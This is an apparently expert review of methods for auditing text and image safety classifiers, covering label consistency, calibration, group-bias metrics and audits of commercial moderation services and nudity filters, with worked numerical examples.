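| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | +3.6 | +6.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | +3.5 | +9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | +7.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The first two columns add up to around 8 or 9% for GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini. Gemini's labels depend on the wording, while most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips happen even when the wording stays the same. Subtracting the repeat rate helps to find the cause, but the total still matters to the operator. Gemini's figure also leaves out rewrites after which the model's output was unreadable. Counting those as flips raises it from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

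A model whose labels didn't depend on its policy would also pass this test, so Weng and colleagues swapped a strict policy for a lenient one. The labels did depend on the policy, since between 32% and 71% of them changed across the five models, and only one of the 516 changes went from safe to unsafe.

The wording of a classifier's instructions can greatly change how it labels the same content. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran several classifiers on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. Rewording the instructions left the dominant type of error, false alarms or misses, unchanged in 11 of 12 comparisons, but that count doesn't show how much the error rates changed. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in one test set under the original instructions and 49% under the reworded ones. Swapping which letter stood for "flag" cut the share of immoral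 actions that OLMo 2 7B missed from 80% to 2%, but raised its false positive rate on acceptable actions from 3% to 73%.

### Translation

If a classifier labels a threat unsafe but its translation safe, either the classifier handles the second language badly or the translation is no longer a threat. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes how the developers of a multilingual guard cleaned their training data by translating each text back into English and comparing its safety label with the original's. An auditor could use the same check to set aside items whose two English labels differ, then count how many of the remaining items get different labels in English and in translation. The check will also remove some borderline items, so auditors should report how many items they set aside.

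Scores for whole test sets suggest that such flips mostly go from unsafe to safe. *SingGuard* (2026) reports 96% precision and 58% recall for Llama Guard 3 on one multilingual set of prompts, and 95% precision and 29% recall on another. The model seldom flags harmless prompts but misses a large share of the harmful ones. These figures don't show how many of the missed prompts it would have caught in English.

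Lowering the threshold for languages where a classifier is weak may not be enough, because a threshold can't separate hateful sentences from harmless ones if their scores overlap. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested how well five open systems rank hateful sentences above harmless ones that contain the same slur or profanity. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the ranking was worse than an individual native speaker's judgement. More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages, but ranking in Arabic and romanised Hindi stayed close to chance. The test used deliberately hard cases, so ordinary posts should be easier.

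### Other classifiers and later versions

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), the largest comparison of hate speech classifiers, tested seven systems on 958,500 hateful sentences and about 380,000 positive and neutral controls. Each hateful sentence was built from a template that combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to act. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2.

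| Average score | Mistral moderation | OpenAI moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, about Christians | 0.970 | 0.814 | 0.588 |
| Hateful, about "woke people" | 0.943 | 0.417 | 0.508 |
| Positive, about white nationalists | above 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.263 |

Some of this spread comes from differences in scale, since a 0.6 from one company needn't mean the same as a 0.6 from another. But in the last two rows, the services also disagree about which content is more hateful. Mistral's service scores praise of white nationalists above hate aimed at "woke people", and OpenAI's does the opposite. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that Mistral's model relies mainly on the group named and OpenAI's on the tone of the sentence.

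They also treat the wide spread of OpenAI's scores as a sign of inconsistency, which is doubtful because the sentences range from mild insults to calls for violence, and a good classifier should score these differently. Template sentences are also simpler than real posts, and several of the language models in the comparison are out of date.

Newer studies also find disagreement, and not only on hate speech. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flagged similar shares of the same chatbot answers (14%, 17% and 20%), but pairwise kappa was only 0.47 to 0.66. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with two general models and found an average kappa of 0.84 in one scenario and 0.44 in another. *Policy Over Purpose* compared several moderation systems with human labels on posts containing slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, and kappa ranged from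 −0.10 to 0.30.

Some disagreement comes from the rules each system applies. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a test, run in partnership with NVIDIA, of many guard models on the same 7,232 prompts. Some models used their built-in categories, while others, such as ShieldGemma, were given a broad policy written by Artificial Analysis. Two models can therefore disagree even when each applies its own rules correctly.

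The auditor should run the same test on a later version of the classifier. If reference labels exist, the auditor should also count corrections (wrong labels that become right) separately from regressions (right labels that become wrong). With 40 corrections and 30 regressions in 1,000 items, accuracy rises by one percentage point, but 7% of the labels change.

Newer versions of a classifier don't always label more consistently. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests, much as a chatbot with a search function might. Across five models, an average of 10.9% of labels flipped, mostly from correct to incorrect. Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate, 24%, while its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, was the most consistent of the three Llama Guards tested. When the models judged chatbots' answers, Llama Guard 4 was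 the most consistent of the three and Llama Guard 3 the least.

### Identical rankings, different labels

Two classifiers can rank posts by severity in the same order and still label many of them differently because they use different thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from their data that OpenAI's service flags hate speech above a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.629. If two classifiers used those thresholds and gave every post identical scores, they would still disagree on the posts that scored between the two thresholds.

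| Score | Posts | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.629 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.629 | 60 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.40 to 0.629 | 140 | Unsafe | Safe |
| Below 0.40 | 800 | Safe | Safe |

Suppose two classifiers rank 1,000 posts in the same order but use different thresholds, so the first flags 200 posts and the second flags 60. Their labels match on 86% of posts, and Cohen's kappa is 0.41. Their AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe item scores above a random safe one, is the same because it depends only on the ranking. The labels can also differ this way when both classifiers use the same threshold, if one gives every post a lower score but keeps the same order.

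An auditor can measure how much disagreement comes from thresholds by adjusting them until both classifiers flag the same share of posts. In this example, that would remove all disagreement. Some would remain between OpenAI's and Mistral's services, because they rank some kinds of sentence in opposite orders.

### Is content scored 0.8 unsafe 80% of the time?

If it is, and the same holds for every other score, the classifier is well calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it falls short. The auditor sorts items into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of items that are actually unsafe, and averages the gaps:

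ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |u_b − s_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N items, u_b is the share of them that is unsafe and s_b is their average score. Here is an example with 1,000 posts.

| Average score | Posts | Actually unsafe | Gap | Gap × share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 2% | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.030 |

The ECE is small (0.064) only because most posts are in the first bin. Just half of the posts scored around 0.8 are unsafe, and these are the posts an operator is most likely to act on.

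Hu's version of ECE compares the model's confidence in the label it chose with how often that label is right. This can hide errors. If 60% of the items scored 0.8 are unsafe and none of those scored 0.2 are, both scores are 20 points too high. But with equal numbers of each, the model is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero.

All six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag* were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a constant T (unrelated to the temperature setting that controls word choice). With Gemma's T of 6.2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.68.

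| Model | T | ECE before | ECE after | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 19% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 15% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 40% | 10% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 10% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 85% | 8% |

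OLMo was among the best calibrated before scaling, yet it missed more than half of the harmful items. The four dedicated guards that Hu tested were better calibrated on average than the general models, with an ECE of about 0.13 on test sets that didn't overlap with their training data. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

Temperature scaling leaves the labels unchanged only if the threshold is 0.5. An operator who removes everything scored above 0.8 would stop removing the item whose score fell from 0.99 to 0.68. Scaling also doesn't change how items rank by confidence, so it can't help an operator choose which ones to send to human reviewers. Choosing them by confidence works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. When Hu left out the half of the items with the least confident labels, the error rate fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma but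 only from 32% to 25% for OLMo.

Even a perfectly calibrated score stops matching the true probability when the prevalence of unsafe content changes. On a test set that is half unsafe, like Hu's, a calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that an item is unsafe. If 1% of real traffic is unsafe and the classifier scores safe and unsafe items as before, the same score means odds of 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it divides the log-odds by a constant, and the correction requires subtracting one. An operator who wants to read scores as probabilities has to check them against a random or weighted labelled sample of its own traffic.

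## Does a text classifier treat some groups differently?

A classifier can misjudge both content about a group and content written by its members. It may miss a post that insults Muslims, which leaves them exposed to abuse. It may also remove a post in which a Muslim quotes such an insult to object to it, because the classifier reacts to the quoted words.

Auditors can usually tell from the text which group a post is about. Identifying the author's group is harder, because posts rarely list the author's ethnicity or religion. An auditor has to rely on what authors say about themselves or on a proxy such as dialect, which misses group members who don't write in that dialect. Most of the tests below concern content about groups.

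### Error rates by group

For each group g, the auditor calculates

FPR_g = P(flag | safe, about g)

FNR_g = P(no flag | unsafe, about g),

and the gaps between groups A and B are FPR_A − FPR_B and FNR_A − FNR_B. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 comments about each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments missed | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Harmless comments flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
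| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The classifier is equally accurate on comments about groups A and B, but it flags four times as many harmless comments about group A as about group B and misses four times as much hate against group B as against group A.

With many groups, auditors often compare each one with the whole test set. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, lists a measure called the false positive equality difference, which is

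FPED = Σ_g |FPR − FPR_g|,

and a counterpart for false negatives. The sum hides which group has the problem and in which direction, and it tends to grow as the auditor adds groups, so the separate rates should appear beside it.

All these figures need reference labels, unlike the gaps in flag rates that Achara and Chhabra reported.

### AUROC within and across groups

Error rates also depend on the threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that use the scores instead. They worked at Jigsaw, which developed Perspective. Each of their first three measures is an AUROC, but they draw the safe and unsafe items from different places:

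Subgroup AUC = P(score of safe, about g < score of unsafe, about g)

BPSN AUC = P(score of safe, about g < score of unsafe, not about g)

BNSP AUC = P(score of safe, not about g < score of unsafe, about g).

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive", where positive means unsafe. In the extreme example below, every comment of a given kind gets the same score.

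| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The subgroup AUC is 1, because the classifier always ranks hate against the group above harmless comments about it. But the BPSN AUC is 0, because every harmless comment about the group scores higher than every unsafe comment about anything else. A threshold of 0.4 would flag all the harmless comments about the group, and one of 0.7 would miss all the unsafe comments about anything else.

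A smaller shift in scores can leave all three measures at 1. To detect it, Borkan and colleagues compare unsafe items with unsafe items:

average equality gap = 1/2 − P(score of unsafe, not about g > score of unsafe, about g).

The gap is 0 when neither set tends to score higher, and 0.5 or −0.5 when one set always scores higher. A second version compares safe items. Borkan and colleagues constructed scores that had the same average for a group as for everything else, but a wider spread. None of the five measures detected the difference, even though some thresholds would produce more errors for that group.

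### Counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs need no reference labels. The auditor changes only the group named and calculates the flip rate.

The direction of the flips matters as much as their number. If a classifier flags 60 of 1,000 sentences only when they say "gay" and another 10 only when they say "straight", the label flips for 7% of the sentences, and the "gay" versions are flagged 5 percentage points more often than the "straight" versions.

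Swapping the group named in a text tests for bias only if both versions deserve the same label under the classifier's policy. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines hate as an attack on a protected characteristic such as religion. It counts abuse of other groups, such as chess players, as harassment. Replacing "Muslims" with "chess players" in an attack should therefore change the hate label. Fasching and Lelkes found that OpenAI's scores differed between hate aimed at Christians and hate aimed at "woke people", and a rule like this one may partly explain the gap.

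### HateCheck: one kind of sentence at a time

Group averages don't show which kinds of sentence cause the errors. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) adapted functional testing from software engineering, which checks one required behaviour at a time. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organizations that monitor online hate or support its victims. They kept 29 of 59 candidate behaviours. Of these, 18 cover ways of expressing hate and 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants", which is paired with "I hate immigrants".

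Röttger and colleagues used templates with a slot for the group's name to cover seven groups roughly equally. Five trained annotators labelled every case, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. Removing doubtful cases left 3,728. Agreement was high partly because the researchers excluded contested content such as humour. A classifier that fails these tests has a clear weakness, but passing them is little evidence of how well it handles borderline posts.

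They tried the tests on Perspective, on another commercial service called SiftNinja, and on two research classifiers built on BERT, an early language model.

| Correct labels | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred of a group | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Neutral statement naming a group | 84.1% | 100% |
| Reclaimed slur | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 15.6% | 79.8% |
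| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 3.8% | 96.2% |

SiftNinja's perfect score on neutral statements means little, because it flagged almost nothing that lacked a slur. Perspective caught nearly all explicit hate but also flagged most of the statements objecting to it. The two BERT classifiers wrongly flagged 79% and 41% of the neutral statements, and their accuracy varied by target group.

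Sabadin and colleagues found that newer systems still have trouble with harmless sentences that contain slurs. Some of the tests are also hard to translate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

Developers can also train a classifier on a published test. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe an early version of OpenAI's moderation classifier that tended to label the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate. They traced this to 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 of them labelled unsafe. The examples came from Röttger and colleagues, who created HateCheck, so that classifier's HateCheck score would partly measure memorization.

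### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran the largest audit of group bias in commercial text services, *Lost in Moderation*. Between March and August 2024 they sent over five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They measured error rates on four data sets, swapped group names in sentences, and estimated which words had caused the errors.

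The table gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate. ToxiGen and SBIC focus on implicit hate, which insults a group through stereotypes or hints, without slurs or open threats.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (implicit, partly AI-written) | 7% / 52% | 39% / 36% | 16% / 64% | 3% / 56% | 1% / 75% |
| SBIC (implicit, real posts) | 13% / 25% | 50% / 22% | 32% / 42% | 9% / 53% | 22% / 55% |
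| Civil Comments (explicit, long) | 8% / 8% | 58% / 2% | 20% / 28% | 17% / 26% | 3% / 21% |
| HateXplain (explicit, short) | 44% / 20% | 77% / 4% | 61% / 10% | 41% / 9% | 42% / 21% |

OpenAI's ToxiGen figures here are corrected. Hartmann and colleagues give a false positive rate of 5.6% and a false negative rate of 33.2%. On a set that is half hateful, those rates imply 80.6% accuracy, but the paper reports 70.3%. Their preliminary version, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, gives 33.2% and 56.0%, which doesn't fit either. Rates of 3.32% and 56.0% reproduce both the accuracy and the F1 score in the two papers, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. If so, OpenAI's service missed over half of the implicit hate in ToxiGen, not a third.

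The clearest result is that classifiers miss implicit hate, although how much they miss depends on the threshold. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUROC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught far more of the hateful sentences. The best results may also overstate how well the services perform, because Jigsaw published Civil Comments itself and, according to the 2024 paper, Amazon may have trained on the data too.

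Hartmann and colleagues compared groups using pinned AUC, which is the AUROC on a sample drawn half from content about the group and half from the full data. Borkan and colleagues had warned that the share of unsafe items in each group can distort this measure, but Hartmann and colleagues balanced their group samples to limit the problem. They conclude that the services handled content about women best and content about LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish people worse. The pinned AUCs for two of the groups show exceptions to this ranking.

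| LGBTQIA+ people / women | Amazon | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 85% / 95% | 72% / 79% | 86% / 94% |
| HateXplain | 90% / 86% | 95% / 86% | 89% / 89% |
| ToxiGen | 69% / 86% | 86% / 82% | 73% / 90% |

OpenAI's service did worse on content about LGBTQIA+ people in one data set and better in the other two, so an auditor who used only one data set could have reached either conclusion. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since ToxiGen has only 202 sentences about women, and the rest may reflect how hard each set's sentences are.

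### Swapped names and suspicious words

Swapping names removes the difference in difficulty. Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 terms for marginalized groups with a counterpart, such as "gay" with "straight", in 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 sentences from HateXplain. They measured the change in score rather than the share of labels that flipped:

score with the dominant group's term − score with the marginalized group's term.

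Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, a difference of −0.06. A negative difference means that the marginalized group's term raised the score. The difference for "Asian" and "White" was +0.12. LGBTQIA+ terms raised scores at every service, and the average difference for "gay" was −0.24. Latinx terms usually lowered scores. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall, while Amazon's reacted most strongly to Muslim and Jewish terms in harmless sentences.

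The templates are better evidence than the HateXplain sentences, 85% of which were hate speech to begin with. One of those sentences says that Jews run the government, which is an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. The same claim about Christians is not, so a good classifier could reasonably score the two differently. The audit also provides little evidence about disability, which the templates don't cover and which appears in only 31 of the HateXplain pairs.

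For the last experiment, Hartmann and colleagues took the sentences that each service had got wrong in ToxiGen and HateXplain and calculated Shapley values for their words. A Shapley value is a word's average effect on the score when software masks different combinations of the other words. For word i in a sentence of n words,

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other words and f is the score when only the words in the set are visible. Terms such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among the words that did most to push harmless sentences over the line. Of the 50 strongest word clusters behind Google's false positives, 26 were identity terms. Words like "lucky" and "health" helped hateful sentences to pass.

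Two of the researchers then sorted a 5% sample of the errors by hand. These are some of the categories for the 928 false positives.

| Share of false positives | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
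| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Hateful after all, or unclear | 13% | 20% | 11% | 23% | 24% |

The table shows that the services flagged counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, but not how often. If 9% of a service's false positives are counter-speech, the service may have flagged nearly all the counter-speech in the data or only a little of it. HateCheck measures how often this happens, but only for its own short sentences. Some of the reference labels were also doubtful, as the last row shows. Of the texts labeled hateful that the services missed, the coders likewise judged 19 to 30% harmless or unclear, depending on the service.

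### Did Google's service flag hate or religion?

Google's results look much worse than the others. ToxiGen contains 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, and the service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. It had similar trouble with sentences about disabled people. Yet swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference to its scores. Hartmann and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with its high error rates on content about Muslims.

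The choice of categories may explain both results. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* lists 16 categories, several of which are topics rather than harms, including religion, health, finance and politics. Hartmann and colleagues took the highest score among the categories they considered relevant to each data set, and their appendix lists all 16 of Google's. If they used religion and health, harmless sentences about Jews, Muslims and disabled people would score high because of their subject. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would change the score little because both words are religious. The finance category could also explain why "tax" was one of the words that contributed most to Google's false positives.

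This explanation isn't certain, because Hartmann and colleagues say the result held under several configurations. The 99% false positive rate they report is weak evidence of bias against Jewish or disabled people until someone repeats the test with only the categories for toxic, insulting and derogatory content.

### Which of these services still operate?

The audit is also more than two years old, and its subjects are disappearing.

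| Service tested in 2024 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-moderation models | Shut down on October 27, 2025 |
| Perspective | Closes after December 31, 2026 |
| Azure Content Moderator | Retires on March 15, 2027 |
| Amazon Comprehend toxicity detection | Available |
| Google Cloud text moderation | Available |

The closing dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* and Microsoft, which is replacing its service with Azure AI Content Safety. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* closes some of Comprehend's functions to new customers, but not toxicity detection. The two remaining services, from Amazon and Google, may also run different models now, since neither company has to keep the 2024 version. OpenAI released its current classifier in September 2024, a month after the audit ended, so none of the figures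 above describe it. Anyone can still use the audit's method to test a newer classifier.

### Dialect and biased reference labels

Dialect tests come closer to measuring how a classifier treats a group's own speech. According to Hartmann and colleagues, early work by Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated more strongly with hate speech than features of "white-aligned English" did. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), a later paper by Sap's group, traced bias in toxicity labels to annotators' beliefs and identities. A classifier trained on such labels can learn the same bias.

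An ordinary audit may fail to find bias that a classifier has learned from labellers' mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts in a dialect are hateful, and labellers mark those 50 as hate along with 100 harmless posts. One classifier has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes, and another makes none.

| | Repeats the labellers' mistakes | Makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 150 | 50 |
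| False positive rate against the labels | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate against the labels | 0% | 67% |
| True false positive rate | 10.5% | 0% |
| True false negative rate | 0% | 0% |

The biased classifier gets a perfect score, and the fair one seems to miss two thirds of the hate. Borkan and colleagues state that their measures assume reliable labels.

If speakers of the dialect relabeled the posts, the auditor would find the 100 mistakes. The auditor could also write each message in both the dialect and standard English and count how often the classifier's label changes. But rewriting a message changes more than swapping a name does, so speakers of both varieties should confirm that the two versions are equally mild or hostile.

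Reclaimed slurs are similarly hard to label, because a labeller who sees only the text has to guess who wrote it. *Policy Over Purpose* found that moderation systems agreed poorly with human labels on posts containing them.

### OpenAI's template remedy

Markov and colleagues found that an earlier version of OpenAI's classifier labelled "black women." as hateful with high confidence. They tried to correct this with artificial training sentences. A template such as "[subject] is selfish" produced a hateful example when they filled the slot with a group and a safe one when they filled it with an object such as "black blanket". They hoped this would stop the classifier from treating a group's name or a negative word as enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

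Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial examples to about 90,000 public ones, which raised their classifier's average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) is high when unsafe items rank near the top. The team measured it on real traffic to OpenAI's service and averaged it over three training runs. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from that traffic raised it much more, to 0.843. When the team used a training method meant to help a classifier trained on public data work on real traffic, the artificial examples slightly lowered average precision, from 0.491 to 0.476.

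None of these figures measures fairness. Average precision can rise while the gap between groups widens, as in this ranking of four comments from highest to lowest score.

| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless, about the group | Harmless, about the group |
| 2 | Hateful | Hateful |
| 3 | Harmless, other | Hateful |
| 4 | Hateful | Harmless, other |
| Average precision | 0.50 | 0.58 |

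Average precision is the mean of the precision at each hateful comment, which is (1/2 + 2/4)/2 before and (1/2 + 2/3)/2 after. Before, a threshold that caught both hateful comments also flagged both harmless ones. After, the only harmless comment it flags is the one about the group, so the gap in false positive rates rises from zero to 100 percentage points.

Another weakness of the templates, as Markov and colleagues describe them, is that every sentence with a group in the slot counts as hateful. A classifier could get all of them right by flagging any sentence that names a group, which is the fault the templates were meant to remove. Harmless sentences about groups, like those in HateCheck, would teach the classifier that naming a group isn't hateful in itself. Markov and colleagues report that the remedy reduced the bias "to some degree", but that they couldn't eliminate it and the word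 "gay" might still raise the hate score.

OpenAI repeated the figures of 0.417 and 0.551 in the fairness and bias section of its June 2026 document for developers and attributed them to an earlier version of the classifier. The document gives the current classifier's average precision by category but no error rates by group, although OpenAI did publish detection rates by racial group for its classifier of child abuse images. Comparing false positive rates on harmless sentences about each group, with and without the templates, would show whether the remedy worked.

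### Equal error rates or equal precision?

Suppose an operator wants a flag to be equally trustworthy whichever group a post is about, and also wants equal error rates. The two goals usually conflict when hate is more common in posts about one group than another. With prevalence p, recall R and false positive rate F, the odds that a flag is correct are

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [R / F].

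If a classifier flags the same share of hateful posts (R) and the same share of safe posts (F) in both groups, the odds that a flagged post is hateful differ between the groups by the same factor as the odds that a post in general is hateful. The only exceptions are classifiers that never flag a safe post or never catch a hateful one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hate | 10% | 2% |
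| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 64% | 25% |

Raising precision for group B to 64% at the same recall would require a false positive rate of 0.9%, and the error rates would no longer be equal. A stricter threshold for posts about group B would lower the false positive rate, but the classifier would also miss more of the hate against that group.

The measure to prioritize depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. If it removes them automatically, the false positive rate is the risk that a harmless post is removed, so equal rates across groups mean that people who write harmless posts face the same risk. If human reviewers check the flags, low precision for one group means that reviewers spend most of their time with that group's flagged posts on harmless ones, and they may start to approve or remove everything out of habit.

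An auditor should also check that the difference in prevalence is real. In the dialect example, the labellers' mistakes raise apparent prevalence from 5% to 15% and would make the biased classifier's precision appear to be 100% when only a third of its flags are correct.

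## Which people and pictures do image classifiers misjudge?

Most audits of image classifiers compare error rates on existing pictures of different people, because auditors can't swap a single word in a photograph as they can in a sentence, for example by replacing "Muslim" with "Christian". These audits mainly cover filters for nudity and sexual content, often called NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers.

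### How image filters work

Early nudity filters measured what share of a picture's pixels were skin-coloured, and were sensitive to lighting and skin colour. According to Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, these filters could also mistake people in bikinis for nudes, especially people with larger bodies.

Later filters learn from labelled pictures instead. NSFW-CNN, a neural network of this kind, scores each picture in five categories, and its users typically flag any picture that scores above 0.7 for "porn". Developers still build such filters, including one from the company Freepik that *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses. It sorts pictures into four levels, from neutral to high, and learned from 100,000 machine-labelled examples.

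Other filters start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a picture shows. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, gives similar embeddings to pictures and texts with similar meanings. LAION, an organization that publishes image data sets, left CLIP unchanged and trained a small network on about 242,000 pictures to turn each embedding into a score.

It is also possible to use CLIP without any further training. The filter compares the picture's embedding x with the embedding t of a phrase such as "nude":

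similarity = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖).

Some image classifiers flag a picture if its similarity to any phrase on a fixed list is above a threshold. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a filter like this, which replaces flagged pictures with black ones.

The newest filters are vision-language models that can take a policy as input. Google built one of them, ShieldGemma 2, from its general model Gemma 3 (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025, *ShieldGemma 2*). But a model that accepts a policy may not follow it. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, paired each of 265 pictures with about seven or eight policies, and nearly every picture was safe under some and unsafe under others. A medical policy might allow nudity that a family policy bans. The policy shift score in the table runs from 0 to 100, and a model earns points only when it correctly changes its label for the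 same picture.

| Model | Accuracy | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0% | – |

About half of the reference labels are "unsafe", so the two guard models did little better than guessing. Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, for this task. The reference labels are imperfect because they come from rules applied to what three other models detected in the pictures.

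### Photographs of women and men

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) is the most detailed audit of image filters by demographic group. Leu and colleagues tested NSFW-CNN, LAION's filter and Stable Diffusion's filter on two public collections of photographs, GCC and MSCOCO, for which annotators had already recorded people's perceived gender and skin tone. They used only pictures in which everyone had the same perceived attribute, such as pictures of only women, and compared these with 11,685 pictures from a collection without people. They assumed that every picture was safe, so they counted every flag as a false positive.

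| Pictures flagged | No people | MSCOCO | GCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 0.42% | 0.61% |
| LAION's filter | 0.01% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.7% |

(The first two figures for NSFW-CNN follow from the published counts of 10 and 49 flagged pictures. The paper gives both rates as about 0.4%.)

LAION's filter flagged one picture without people and 834 in GCC. Most of the people in the flagged pictures were women.

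| Pictures flagged, women / men | MSCOCO | GCC |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.8% / 0.2% | 1.2% / 0.2% |
| LAION's filter | 5.1% / 0.8% | 18.5% / 0.7% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 1.2% / 1.2% | 5.5% / 4.1% |

The largest gap is 17.9 percentage points, for LAION's filter on GCC. Cleaning GCC with that filter would raise the ratio of men to women in its pictures from 1.75 to about 2.1. Stable Diffusion's filter also relies on CLIP but had a much smaller gap on GCC and almost none on MSCOCO, so CLIP alone doesn't explain the result for LAION's filter.

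Nobody checked that the photographs were all safe, but unsafe pictures can hardly explain the gap, because about 720 of the roughly 750 flagged GCC pictures of women would have to be unsafe. A more plausible explanation is that women in GCC wear more revealing clothes than men, since the collection comes from the open web with little screening. Flagging a safe picture of a woman in a swimsuit would still be an error, but the filter might be reacting to the swimsuit rather than to her gender.

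Leu and colleagues looked for the cause with RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture and records how the score changes. The face usually had the most effect on the score from LAION's filter. In one picture, the filter responded to a woman's face rather than to the much more exposed man beside her. It flagged few men, and many of those had features associated with femininity. These observations suggest that the filter has learned to treat women's faces as a sign of sexual content, although they come from selected examples. Stable Diffusion's filter had a different weakness: it flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

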